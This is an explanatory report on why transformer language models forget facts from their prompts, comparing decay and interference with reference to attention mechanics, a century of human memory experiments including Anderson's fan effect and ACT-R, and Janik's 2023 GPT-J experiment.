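# Interference and decay in transformer recall of facts about the same subject

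## What forgetting means for a model that can reread its whole prompt

Forgetting can be explained by decay, in which a memory fades over time, or by interference, in which the memory remains but similar memories hinder its recall. Psychologists developed both ideas for people, and researchers now apply them to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For these models, the memory is usually a fact from the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Paul has a guitar", goes on for several paragraphs about other things, and ends with the unfinished sentence "Paul has a". A model that continues with "guitar" has recalled the fact. Models do not always do this, and other information about Paul can make it harder. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) reports that the open model GPT-J recalled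 such facts less well after further facts about the same people than after meaningless filler of similar length.

A language model has no obvious reason to forget anything in its prompt. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier recurrent networks read text one word at a time and compressed it into a single state, so an early fact could be lost at any later step. A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier word and can draw directly on any of these records, however far back. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, concludes that forgetting must come from how the model retrieves and uses an earlier item, because the item itself remains available.

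The newest models fail much less often than GPT-J did. One common test, described in LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, hides several instances of a repeated request in a long conversation and requires the model to retrieve a particular one. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that Astra scored 96.3% on the eight-instance version at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models still make mistakes on harder tasks. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs of 2,048 operations from a warehouse or a software release and asked about the current state. The model answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and all 40 when a snapshot supplied the final state. Without the snapshot, it had to work through a chain of operations as well as recall them.

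### How attention finds a fact

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The model keeps one running vector for each position in the text, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

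Each layer has a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately, and attention heads, which are the only components that carry information from one position to another. When a model completes "Paul lives in" with "Dublin", at least one head, and more likely several in different layers, must have moved information from the early sentence to the end of the prompt.

A head finds that information by similarity. It multiplies the running vectors by learned matrices to produce three more vectors. The *query* comes from the position where the model is about to predict the next token. Every position up to that point has a *key*, which the head compares with the query, and a *value vector*, which holds the content that the head passes on. (A value vector is a different thing from the value of a fact. The fact "Paul lives in Dublin" has a subject, Paul, a relation, lives in, and a value,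 Dublin.) For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and value vectors $v_j$, the computation is

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{s_\ell}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The score $s_j$ is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key, keeps the scores small enough for training to work well. The middle expression is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. A fact's *attention share* is the total weight on its tokens.

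The attention weights sum to one, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. If the target scores $\Delta$ higher than each of $K$ other positions, its weight is $1/(1+Ke^{-\Delta})$, which Gong uses as a lower bound for cases where the gap is at least $\Delta$. To take invented numbers, a thousand irrelevant tokens that each score 8 below the target leave it with 75% of the weight, while ten that each score only 2 below it leave it with 42%.

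A model can give the right fact a good share of its attention and still answer wrongly. After attention locates a fact, later steps, called the *readout*, must turn its content into an output. Gong tested both stages on a task in which the model reports whether the current letter matches the one a set number of places back. In 84% or more of the matches that the models missed (medians across models), the attention heads responsible for the task still gave the right item at least as much weight as its neighbours, so most of these errors arose in the readout.

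### The cache

Language models write one token at a time. To avoid recomputing every key and value vector at each step, a model stores them in a key-value cache, which holds one key and one value vector for every token, in every layer, for each head that keeps its own. The cache takes a lot of memory. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) gives a figure of about 26 gigabytes for a prompt of 100,000 tokens on the mid-sized model Qwen-2.5-32B. With the cache, a transformer makes exactly the predictions it would make if it reread the whole prompt before writing each token.

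Some systems save memory by evicting entries from the cache. Wesch and colleagues test budgets at which only 1 or 2% of the entries remain visible to attention. Once a fact's entries are gone, the model can't access it, which is forgetting in the ordinary sense. The puzzle is why models that keep every entry also forget.

Entries in a full cache also never change. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so text after "Paul lives in Dublin" can't alter that sentence's key and value vectors. Later text can only compete with them for attention when the model processes the question. Earlier text can compete in the same way, but it can also interfere by influencing the sentence's vectors when the model computes them.

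*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this averaging does not blur the text beyond recovery. Under standard training from a random start, two different prompts lead, with probability one, to different final vectors at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no exception. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a model's internal vectors. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the vector there, and then moves on to the next. Rounding the model's numbers to save space could in principle break the guarantee. Even where the guarantee holds, a vector that identifies a prompt uniquely may hold a fact in a form that the model cannot use, so the theorem rules out erasure but does not show how well a model will recall anything.

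### Position in place of time

Elapsed time does not affect this mechanism, since the cache is the same whether the next token arrives after a millisecond or a day. The model uses token position instead. The attention formula alone ignores word order, so designers have to add it, and many current models use rotary position encoding. As Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, this method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest, in the standard setting, by about a ten-thousandth of that. When the head compares a query with a key, the rotations partly cancel, so the score depends on the content of the two vectors and the number of tokens between them.

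Janik calls position encoding "effectively the only proxy for time" in transformers. Decay can therefore only mean that recall gets worse as distance in tokens grows. Rotary encoding allows this loss but does not require it. Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, some key gets the most attention weight at exactly that distance.

### Recall as a matter of output

A transformer has no separate memory store to examine, so Janik defines recall by the model's output. The prompt lists facts such as "Paul lives in Dublin. Ann lives in Madrid", then has some other text, and ends with "Paul lives in". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Janik counts the answer as correct if "Dublin" ranks first among the nouns. The method needs no instructions, so a failure cannot come from misunderstanding them. Probability is a finer measure than rank, since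 it can drop from 0.9 to 0.5 while "Dublin" stays in first place. With many commercial chatbots, researchers see only the written answer, so it helps to record which wrong answer the model gave.

Recall in this sense can fail while the information is still present in the model. Guo and colleagues gave models a series of changes to a preference, asked for the latest one, and collected the cases in which the model returned an outdated one. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the current preference from the model's last-layer vector at the point of answering. On these wrong answers, the probe gave the correct preference, one of 21 candidates, an average probability of 84.8% in a Qwen model and 82.2% in a Llama model. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 3.2 to 6.4%. The probe scored about 7% lower on errors than on correct answers, so the information was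 somewhat harder to read when the model failed. Saying that a transformer has forgotten a fact therefore means that the correct value has lost probability or rank.

All this concerns *in-context recall*, the recall of facts from the prompt. Models also learn facts in training, such as that Dublin is in Ireland, and store them in their weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed while a model processes a prompt. Janik likens the weights to human long-term memory. Further training can change the weights and so overwrite a fact stored there, which cannot happen to a fact in the cache. Experiments on in-context recall avoid testing facts learned in training by pairing common first names with arbitrary cities or possessions, so that the model can find the answer only in the prompt.

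### Telling decay from interference

*Decay* is loss of recall caused by distance alone, regardless of the material in between. *Interference* is loss of recall caused by other material that resembles the target or shares its *cue*, the part of the question that the model matches against memory, such as Paul's name. Psychologists divide interference by direction, as does *M³Eval* (2026), a benchmark of memory for video. In *proactive* interference, earlier material disturbs the recall of later material, and *retroactive* interference is the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 language models in both directions by repeatedly updating a value, then asking for either the first value or the latest.

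To test for interference, an experimenter can keep the number of tokens between the fact and the question the same in two prompts, and fill the space with facts about Paul in one and irrelevant text in the other. If recall is worse in the first prompt, distance cannot be the reason. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) kept distance fixed by always asking for the last value in a stream of updates, which came just before the question. Accuracy still fell towards zero as earlier values accumulated. But each update also made the prompt longer, so total length could have been the cause. Guo and colleagues controlled for length by padding prompts to equal length with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the added text was all padding, and got worse as old values replaced it.

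A test for decay instead keeps the kind of content the same and varies the amount. This is harder to do cleanly because a transformer has no equivalent of an empty pause. Distance normally comes from tokens, and every token takes at least a little attention weight. The usual compromise is *neutral filler*, text that lengthens the prompt without resembling the target. Janik, for example, repeated the words "Humpty Dumpty". Any loss that filler causes combines the effects of position and of spreading attention over more tokens. This report counts both as decay because neither depends on what the text is about.

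A drop in recall with distance is weak evidence of decay if the text in between is full of similar facts. In *MINTEval* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, performance on questions about the history of short, simple stories dropped sharply the further back the answer lay, which looks like decay. Adding dates and times to the facts and the questions made similar facts easier to tell apart, and much of the drop disappeared even though the answers lay as far back as before.

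### Kinds of intervening text

The outcome of such experiments depends on what kind of text comes between the fact and the question. If the target is "Paul lives in Dublin", the possibilities differ in whether they share its subject and its relation:

| Kind of text | Example | Same subject? | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible fact | "Paul is a physicist" | Yes | No |
| Rival value | "Paul lives in Madrid" | Yes | Yes |
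| Same relation, other subject | "Ann lives in Madrid" | No | Yes |
| Neutral filler | "Humpty Dumpty" | No | No |

The same kinds of text can also come before the target, where any harm they do is proactive.

Compatible facts and rival values about Paul test a model in different ways. Adding the compatible fact that Paul is a physicist doesn't change the answer to where he lives, so nothing in the text would justify a wrong answer. A rival value makes the question ambiguous. If Paul lives in Dublin on one line and in Madrid on another, the experimenter has to specify whether the first or the latest city counts, and the model has to work out which came when. A model that fails with rival values may therefore have trouble with order or with the rule for updates, and may still handle compatible facts well.

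When a prompt gives the same kind of fact about two subjects, the model can confuse them and give an answer of the right type for the wrong subject. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) used such prompts. One passage, for example, described an invented fabric, followed by either a few filler sentences about how it feels or a paragraph about a second fabric that covered the same attributes, such as the plant it came from. Each tested fact appeared once in each version, so the difference in recall between the versions measures interference.

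These distinctions also matter outside attention. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) applied a similar scheme to agents that look up notes in an external store, with the target note always in the same place. When the retriever matched words, unrelated notes lowered one performance score by 0.02, while notes that gave a conflicting entry for the same item lowered it by 0.50. Such a retriever has no attention heads or position encoding, but like a transformer it looks things up by similarity, which may be enough by itself to make similar entries compete.

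## Decay and interference in human memory

In the handbook chapter *Interference theory*, MacLeod credits John Bergström with what seem to be the first experiments on interference in memory. In 1893 Bergström timed people as they sorted a deck of 80 cards into piles, according to which of ten words or pictures each card showed. They then sorted the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took much longer, and people often put cards where the old piles had been. To check that they were not just tired, Bergström also had people sort a second deck with different words or pictures, which took hardly any longer than the first. The interference was proactive, meaning that an old habit disturbed a new one, and it weakened as the gap between the two sorts grew from 3 seconds to 8 minutes.

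Most psychologists of the time nevertheless thought that memories simply faded. In 1914, Edward Thorndike turned this belief into a "law of disuse", under which a connection between a situation and a response weakens during any period when a person does not use it.

### Sleep and the law of disuse

In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach tested whether time alone weakens a memory, in which case people should forget as much asleep as they do over the same period awake. Two students who lived and slept in the laboratory learned lists of nonsense syllables at various times of the day and night. According to Schmidt, in *Cognitive Psychology Lectures*, they tried to recall the syllables either immediately or 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours later, after sleep or ordinary daytime activity. They forgot far less when they had slept. *Visual memory*, a review that replots the results, notes that forgetting stopped once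 the students fell asleep but continued while they were awake.

The result counts against any decay that runs at the same speed whatever a person is doing. It does not prove that interference caused the waking losses, because sleep may do more than keep new experiences away. Decay might be slower in a sleeping brain, or sleep might strengthen memories. Fenn and Hambrick (2012) had people learn word pairs, tested them 12 hours later, after a day awake or a night's sleep, and counted the items they had lost and gained. The sleepers lost fewer items and gained more. Protection from interference would explain the smaller losses but would not easily explain the larger gains. The two groups differed more in losses than in gains.

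John McGeoch attacked the law of disuse in 1932, partly on conceptual grounds. Iron rusts over time, but a chemical reaction causes the rust, and McGeoch thought that forgetting likewise needed a cause other than time. He proposed that activities between learning and recall interfere with the memory, and that the conditions at recall may differ from those at learning, so a person may lack the right cue even when the memory is undisturbed.

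McGeoch's conceptual argument does not rule out decay, because some process in the brain could break memories down, just as iron rusts without any competition from other iron. McGeoch's practical objection is harder to answer. *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* quotes McGeoch as saying that it is "virtually impossible" to change the period of disuse without changing the events that fill it. People are always doing or experiencing something during that period.

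### Similar material and earlier lists

An experimenter can still keep the time constant and vary what fills it. In 1920 Edward Robinson gave 15 people three minutes to study a set of four-digit numbers, then had them spend three minutes studying more four-digit numbers, multiplying numbers, studying consonants or poetry, or reading prose. Only studying more four-digit numbers did much harm to their recall of the first set. Later work often used word pairs, and *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* describes the design. People learn a pair such as "knee–bone" in one list and "knee–bend" in the next. For comparison, other pairs have a different cue in each list. Worse recall of "bone" than of the comparison pairs shows retroactive interference, and worse recall of "bend" shows proactive interference.

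The retroactive effect could also arise because new learning weakens the older memory. In 1940 Melton and Irwin found that more practice on a second list harmed recall of the first list more, yet produced fewer wrong answers taken from the second. If the answers were only competing at recall, those intrusions should have become more common. Melton and Irwin concluded that learning the second list also weakened memory of the first, a process they called unlearning. Barnes and Underwood (1959) tried to remove the competition by asking for both answers to each cue, but recall of the first answer still fell as people practised the second. Unlearning remains disputed, and some later models of memory leave it out. It would be a form of interference that changes the stored memory itself, which a transformer's cache rules out for facts in a prompt.

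Retroactive interference did not explain why people in laboratories forgot much of a list within a day even when they learned no other list in between. In 1957 Benton Underwood collected published experiments in which people had learned a final list and recalled it 24 hours later, and plotted their recall against the number of lists they had learned before it. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, people who had learned only one list recalled 70 to 80% of it, while those who had learned twenty earlier lists recalled about 20% of their final list. Because the delay was the same in every case, it could not account for the difference.

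Underwood was comparing experiments that may have differed in other ways, but he and Greenberg had already found in their own study that recall fell steeply when people had learned earlier lists. He estimated that psychologists had overstated the normal rate of forgetting perhaps threefold, because their participants had almost always learned several lists. Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose 1885 forgetting curve had been the model for later work, had learned vast numbers of them. Underwood suggested that things people had learned outside the laboratory could explain the 20 to 30% they forgot after learning a single list. That is possible, but experimenters cannot test it by removing a lifetime of earlier learning.

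### Forgetting within seconds

Decay seemed to have better support over very short periods. In 1959 Peterson and Peterson read people three consonants and had them count backwards from a three-digit number to stop them rehearsing. Recall fell from almost perfect after 3 seconds to below 10% after 18. Numbers are not much like consonants and seemed unlikely to interfere with them, so the loss appeared to be decay.

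Keppel and Underwood (1962) analysed the first three trials separately, whereas the earlier study had averaged over many. On the first trial, people forgot almost nothing, however long they counted. In one of the experiments, recall levelled off at 99% on the first trial but at 58% by the third. The counting was the same each time, and the main difference was that people had already seen other consonants by the later trials. A slight weakening would be hard to detect when recall is at 99%, so the experiment cannot exclude all decay, but it does show that 18 seconds of counting is not enough to produce the large losses that Peterson and Peterson found.

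Recall on the later trials still got worse the longer people counted. One explanation is that people gradually lose track of which consonants belong to which trial. The counting may also interfere, since a person subtracting 3 from 743 has to keep 743 in mind (Berman, Jonides and Lewis, 2009).

In *Primary Memory*, Waugh and Norman (1965) separated the number of seconds from the number of items by having people listen to lists of 16 digits, read at either one or four digits per second. The last digit was a probe that had occurred exactly once before in the list, and people had to write down the digit that had followed it there. In the shortened list 5, 8, 2, 9, 8, for example, the answer is 2. The listeners were to think only of the latest digit and never go back over earlier ones.

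Decay and interference accounts predict different results here. Three digits after the target take three seconds in a slow list but less than one in a fast list. If recall depends on time, three later digits in the slow list should reduce recall as much as twelve in the fast one. If it depends on the number of later digits, speed should make no difference. Recall fell steeply as the number of later digits increased, to about 7% after twelve, while the effect of speed was small and not statistically reliable.

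Only four students took part, though each point on the combined curve is based on 200 answers. Any student who rehearsed despite the rule against it had more time to do so in the slow lists, which could have hidden some decay. The delays lasted only seconds, and the later items were all digits, like the target. The experiment therefore shows that similar items harm recall much more than a few extra seconds do, but it did not test dissimilar items.

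The steep curve raised another question, because people who hear a long list of words can often recall some from the middle. Waugh and Norman proposed that a word can be in a small "primary" store, from which new items push out old ones, in a larger "secondary" store, which it may enter when a person rehearses it, or in both. If $P(i)$ is the probability that an item with $i$ later items is still in the primary store, and $S(i)$ the probability that it is in the secondary store, the probability of recall is

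$$R(i) = P(i) + S(i) - P(i)\,S(i)$$

The last term avoids double-counting items that are in both stores. Waugh and Norman estimated $S$ from the flat middle part of published recall curves, where it ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and calculated $P$ for the last few words. Most of these values of $P$ lay fairly close to the curve from the digit experiment. Some data from tasks with backward counting also fitted the curve if each spoken number counted as one interfering item, which Waugh and Norman admitted was an arbitrary assumption.

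*The effect of processing load* describes a later experiment that filled a delay of up to 12 seconds with a task based on colours and colour words. In the easy version each word matched its colour, and in the difficult version, the Stroop task, it did not. After 12 seconds, people given the difficult version did 61% as well on the memory test as people given the easy version at a slow pace. The easy version also harmed memory more at a faster pace, with more items in the same time. Time alone can't explain these differences. Similarity to the memorised items does not explain the difficult version's extra harm either, because both versions used the same colours and words. The difficult version may have left people less attention for keeping the items in mind. People forgot rapidly even with the slow, easy version, and the experiment does not show whether decay or the task was responsible.

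### Cue overload

If interference blocks access to a memory without destroying it, a better cue should bring the memory back. Wickens, Born and Allen (1963) showed that the decline in recall over successive trials largely disappears when the type of material changes. In the usual version of this experiment, people try to remember the names of fruits on three trials, do worse each time, and improve sharply when the fourth trial uses animals.

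Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) then used a change that people did not notice by themselves. They showed people three games on each of four trials, with outdoor games on the first three trials and indoor games on the fourth. People who heard nothing about the change did not improve on the fourth trial. People did improve if the experimenters mentioned it beforehand, and also if they mentioned it only at recall, when it was too late to affect how people had learned the games. "Indoor games" was a better cue than "games" because it applied to three items instead of twelve.

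Watkins and Watkins (1975) gave the name cue overload to the idea that a cue retrieves any one item less well as it becomes connected to more items. They used it to explain the build-up of proactive interference, in which forgetting increases over trials. The principle applies whether the other items came before or after the target, and whether or not they contradict it.

McGeoch's second cause, changed context, is another explanation. Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988) built a model in which a person's mental context drifts over time, so the context at recall overlaps less with the context at learning. In this model, forgetting increases with time even though the stored memories do not decay. Drift probably contributes to many results, but it does not seem sufficient on its own. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) obtained a result that fits interference from similar material in memory but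 is hard to explain with models based only on changing context.

### The fan effect

John Anderson measured cue overload by varying the number of facts linked to each cue. In his 1974 experiment, participants studied 26 sentences that put a person in a place, such as "A hippie is in the park", "A hippie is in the church" and "A lawyer is in the store". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences, and this number is called its fan. Participants then saw studied sentences mixed with new combinations of the same people and places, and judged as quickly as they could whether they had studied each one. Anderson (1983) explains that he preferred invented facts because real ones differ in too many uncontrolled ways.

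ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial for a computer model of human thought, lists the average times. For sentences that people had studied, they were, in seconds:

| | Person in 1 sentence | Person in 2 sentences | Person in 3 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place in 1 sentence** | 1.111 | 1.174 | 1.222 |
| **Place in 2 sentences** | 1.167 | 1.198 | 1.222 |
| **Place in 3 sentences** | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.357 |

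People took about a quarter of a second longer to respond when both the person and the place had three facts than when each had one. Response times for new combinations rose similarly, from 1.197 to 1.465 seconds. The individual cells are a little uneven, but the overall trend is clear.

Slower recognition might mean only that people had learned the sentences with larger fans less well. In 1981 Anderson gave people extra study on the material that suffered interference, until they could recall it as often as the comparison material. They still recalled it more slowly. Response times can therefore show interference even when people recall both sets of material equally often.

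These sentences put one person in several places, so in form they resemble rival values more than compatible facts. But all the studied sentences remain correct, and people never have to work out where the hippie is now or which sentence replaced another.

### The fan effect in ACT-R

ACT-R explains the slowdown by limited activation. Each stored fact $i$ has an activation $A_i$, which determines how fast the model can retrieve it. Leaving out a term for random noise, the equations are

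$$T_i = F e^{-A_i}, \qquad A_i = B_i + \sum_j S_{ji}\,W_j, \qquad \text{where } S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

The base level $B_i$ depends on how recently and how often a person has used the fact. The sum adds the support from the cues in the question, here the person and the place. The weight $W_j$ is the share of attention that cue $j$ receives, normally one half each when there are two cues. The strength $S_{ji}$ measures how strongly the cue points to the fact, and it falls with the logarithm of the cue's fan. The retrieval time $T_i$ falls exponentially as activation rises. The tutorial sets the constants $S$ and $F$ to 1.6 and 0.63 to fit Anderson's data, and sets $B_i$ to zero for every sentence.

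ACT-R also connects every cue to itself, so $\text{fan}_j$ is one more than the number of sentences that contain cue $j$. For "A lawyer is in the store", where each word occurs in only one sentence, each fan is 2 and each strength is $1.6 - \ln 2 = 0.907$. The activation is the average of the two strengths, also 0.907, and retrieval takes $0.63\,e^{-0.907} = 0.254$ seconds. Reading the words, starting the retrieval and pressing the key take another 0.83 seconds, for a total of 1.084 seconds.

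Now suppose the person appears in three sentences and the place still appears in one. The person's fan is 4, and its strength drops to $1.6 - \ln 4 = 0.214$. The activation becomes $0.5 \times 0.214 + 0.5 \times 0.907 = 0.560$, retrieval takes 0.360 seconds, and the total is 1.190 seconds. The two additional facts about the person add about a tenth of a second.

With two equally weighted cues and a base level of zero, the three equations reduce to one:

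$$T = F e^{-S} \sqrt{\text{fan}_{\text{person}} \times \text{fan}_{\text{place}}}$$

The model treats people and places alike, so it predicts 1.190 seconds whether the person has three facts and the place one or the reverse. The participants averaged 1.222 and 1.153 seconds in those two cases. Over all 18 conditions, including the new combinations, the predictions correlated with the measured times at 0.864 and differed from them by 0.049 seconds on average. The tutorial chose $S$ and $F$ to fit the same data, so this agreement shows that the equations can describe the fan effect, but not that they would have predicted its size.

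The new combinations also constrain the model, because it must take longer to reject them as the fan grows. It rejects a new combination by retrieving a studied sentence with the same person or the same place and answering no because the other word is different. A larger fan slows that retrieval too. If the model instead searched for the exact sentence and answered no when it found nothing, rejections would take the same time whatever the fan. The logarithm in the equation for strength is also relevant to transformers, because a logarithm appears when softmax divides attention among equally good matches.

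### One situation or several

The ACT-R equations include the number of facts but not how they fit together. Radvansky and Zacks (1991) thought that how facts fit together mattered, because people combine them into a mental model of a situation. To take an invented example, a lamp, a chair and a clock in one library form one situation, while a lamp that is in a library, a school and a shop is part of three. The library in the first case and the lamp in the second both have a fan of three. If people store one model for each situation, only the lamp in three places should cause much interference, because it leads to several competing models.

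Sohn, Anderson and colleagues (2004) report in *Differential fan effect and attentional focus* that adding objects to a location slowed people less than adding locations to an object. Anderson and Reder had offered an ACT-R explanation of such differences in 1999, and Radvansky replied that year in *The Fan Effect*.

ACT-R's equations can produce the difference if the two cues have unequal weights. If people give 80% of their attention to the object and 20% to the location, the location's fan will have much less effect on retrieval time. This explanation needs an independent reason to expect those weights. The situation account also needs an independent way to tell which facts belong together, or it could explain any result afterwards. The two accounts differ on compatible facts. Under the situation account, the facts that Paul is a physicist, lives in Dublin and has a guitar could all be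 part of one picture of him, so a larger fan need not impair retrieval much.

### The case for decay

ACT-R also contains decay. The fan model sets the base level to zero, but in its usual form the base level falls with the time since each use of a fact:

$$B_i = \ln \sum_k t_k^{-d}$$

Here $t_k$ is the time since the $k$th use and $d$ is normally 0.5. A fact that a person has met only once has $B_i = -0.5 \ln t$, so each doubling of its age lowers its activation by $0.5 \ln 2$, or about 0.35. In the worked example, raising the person's fan from one sentence to three lowered activation by exactly the same amount. ACT-R treats decay and interference as two terms in one sum, so a slow response alone cannot show which one caused it. The formula also does not specify what happens in the brain as $t$ grows, so it leaves McGeoch's question about the cause unanswered.

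MacLeod cites the neuroscientists Hardt, Nader and Nadel (2013), who have since defended decay as a way for the brain to keep memory up to date. *Survival of the Fittest* describes newer models of this kind, in which an active process removes obsolete memories according to their relevance or recency. Such a process would give decay a cause other than the passage of time. Unlike in the older idea of passive fading, what a memory is about could affect how long it lasts.

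Decay may matter more for some kinds of memory than others. *United We Fall* describes an experiment on recollection, in which people remember an event itself, and familiarity, in which they only sense that they have met something before. Recollection declined with the time between study and test, while familiarity declined when the experimenters added interference. This suggests that the two are forgotten for different reasons, and fits the view that different parts of the brain support them. However, the participants had other experiences between study and test that could have interfered, so the decline with time does not prove decay. MacLeod, citing Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2014) among others, thinks it may be impossible to eliminate every interfering event.

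Some models of working memory, which holds information for seconds while a person uses it, now include both decay and interference. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* describes a model in which time weakens the links between items and their positions in a list, while distracting material damages the items themselves. When attention is free, it can refresh the links and repair the items. Such a model could explain why a difficult task harms memory more than an easy one of the same length.

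MacLeod himself favours interference. He writes that psychologists largely abandoned decay as a principal cause of forgetting long ago, and that interference may explain all forgetting. *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a systematic review, includes Altmann and Gray's less one-sided conclusion that decay and interference are functionally related. This may mean that an old memory interferes less with a new one once it has faded. Bergström's card sorters had less trouble with the old piles after a longer break, and in 1934 Abraham Maslow found that people recalled a second list better when more time had passed since the first.

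## The 2023 experiment on GPT-J

In 2023, Janik tried to separate decay from interference in a language model, GPT-J, as psychologists had been trying to do in people for about a century. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, or weights (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021, *GPT-J-6B*). According to EleutherAI's *GPT-J*, it was the largest publicly available GPT-3-style model when it was released. It had been trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

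GPT-J is weak by current standards. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on ten short memory tests. In one test, the models read statements such as "Alice lives in New York" and "Alice moved to Boston", then answered questions about who lived where. All nine models were almost perfect on all ten tests. GPT-J's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would fail, though the conditions in which it failed may still point to a cause.

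*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) had already varied the length of the text between two copies of a word list and found that the length made little difference to GPT-2's memory of the first copy. Janik appears to have been the first to compare the effect of filler with that of further facts about the same people.

### The design

Each prompt in the forgetting experiment began with ten facts of the form "Paul has a guitar", each about a different person. Some intervening text followed, and the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Paul has a". The model succeeded if it ranked "guitar" above every other noun. Janik drew the people and objects from lists of 20 names and 20 nouns and shuffled both lists 30 times, so that no memorable name or object could bias the results. Every object was a single token and began with a consonant, because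 a switch from "a" to "an" would have hinted at the answer.

Janik ran the whole procedure with five random seeds, which gave 150 answers for each position in the list. If those answers are independent, the standard error is up to 4 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring positions mean little.

To imitate decay, Janik filled the gap with "Humpty Dumpty" and varied the number of repetitions. To imitate interference, Janik put ten distracting facts in the gap, with ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" before them and ten after. There were three lists of distracting facts:

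- the colours of ten countries, such as "The color of France on the map is blue"
- the occupations of ten people who were not in the original list
- the occupations of the ten people who were in the original list, such as "Paul is a physicist"

None of these facts contradicts the original ones. The comparison prompt had ten more repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" in place of the distracting facts.

### What GPT-J forgot

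Recall declined slowly as the filler grew beyond about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty". Distracting facts lowered recall much more than filler of similar length, and facts about the same people's occupations lowered it most. Janik shows the sizes of these losses only in graphs.

The same people's occupations also changed which facts the model remembered. GPT-J normally recalled the first and last facts in a list better than those in the middle, as people do. Its recall of the first two or three facts and the last one or two changed little with the length of the list. After the model read the occupations of the same people, it no longer recalled the last facts better than the middle ones. Janik reports this only for the same people. Other people's occupations put a similar amount of text between the last facts and the question, so distance is unlikely to be the reason.

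The distracting facts always came after the facts the model had to recall, so the experiment measured retroactive interference. It did not test whether learning someone's occupation first would make it harder for the model to recall what they own.

### Why the two occupation lists matter most

The facts about countries and their colours differ from the original facts in subject, wording, length and type of answer, so their effect on recall is hard to attribute to any one of these differences. The two occupation lists, by contrast, have the same format, number of facts and pool of occupations, and differ only in whose occupations they give. Janik shuffled the names, so any name could appear in either group. The greater loss of recall when the list covers the people in the original facts must therefore come from the repetition of their names or from something that follows from it. In the terms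 Anderson used for human memory, adding these people's occupations raises each person's fan from one to two.

Two other known effects could make occupations distracting, but they apply to both lists. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that five models gave a higher probability to any word that had already appeared in the prompt, even a single random word. That probability was usually tiny and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. After either list, "physicist" should become a more likely completion of "Paul has a". This may help explain why occupations harm recall, but not why the same people's occupations harm it more.

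An occupation could also suggest a possession, as when the word "musician" makes "violin" more likely. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) studied this kind of influence in nine newer models. The models were given, for example, a statement that Henry likes koalas and then completed a sentence about Michael's favourite food. Their answers tended to be closer in meaning to koalas than their answers without the statement about Henry. In four of the nine models, the influence was stronger when the two sentences named different people than when they named the same person. If GPT-J behaved similarly, this influence would not produce the difference between Janik's two lists. However, the newer models were making up answers, while GPT-J had a stated fact to recall.

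Giving a second fact about Paul also means mentioning Paul again, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. A useful control would repeat the names in sentences with almost no information about the people. The occupation is also the last fact given about Paul, so GPT-J may have given more weight to the latest mention of a name. Putting the occupations before the possessions would test that. Some of the interference may also have come from the similar wording of "Paul is a" and "Paul has a". Janik did not try a distracting fact such as "Paul lives in Dublin", which has the same subject but is worded less like the question.

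### Extra text that helps

With little or no filler, recall was very poor. It rose steeply as Janik added repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" and peaked at around ten. Janik calls this delay a "memory formation time" and notes that one would instead expect a fact to be easiest to recall immediately.

One possible explanation, which Janik did not test, is that the model treated the question as the next item in the list. After ten sentences that each give a new person a new object, "Paul has a" could look like the start of an eleventh, and the pattern would favour an object that has not yet appeared. Filler would then help by separating the question from the list. If this is right, the wrong answers at short distances should mostly be objects that are not in the list.

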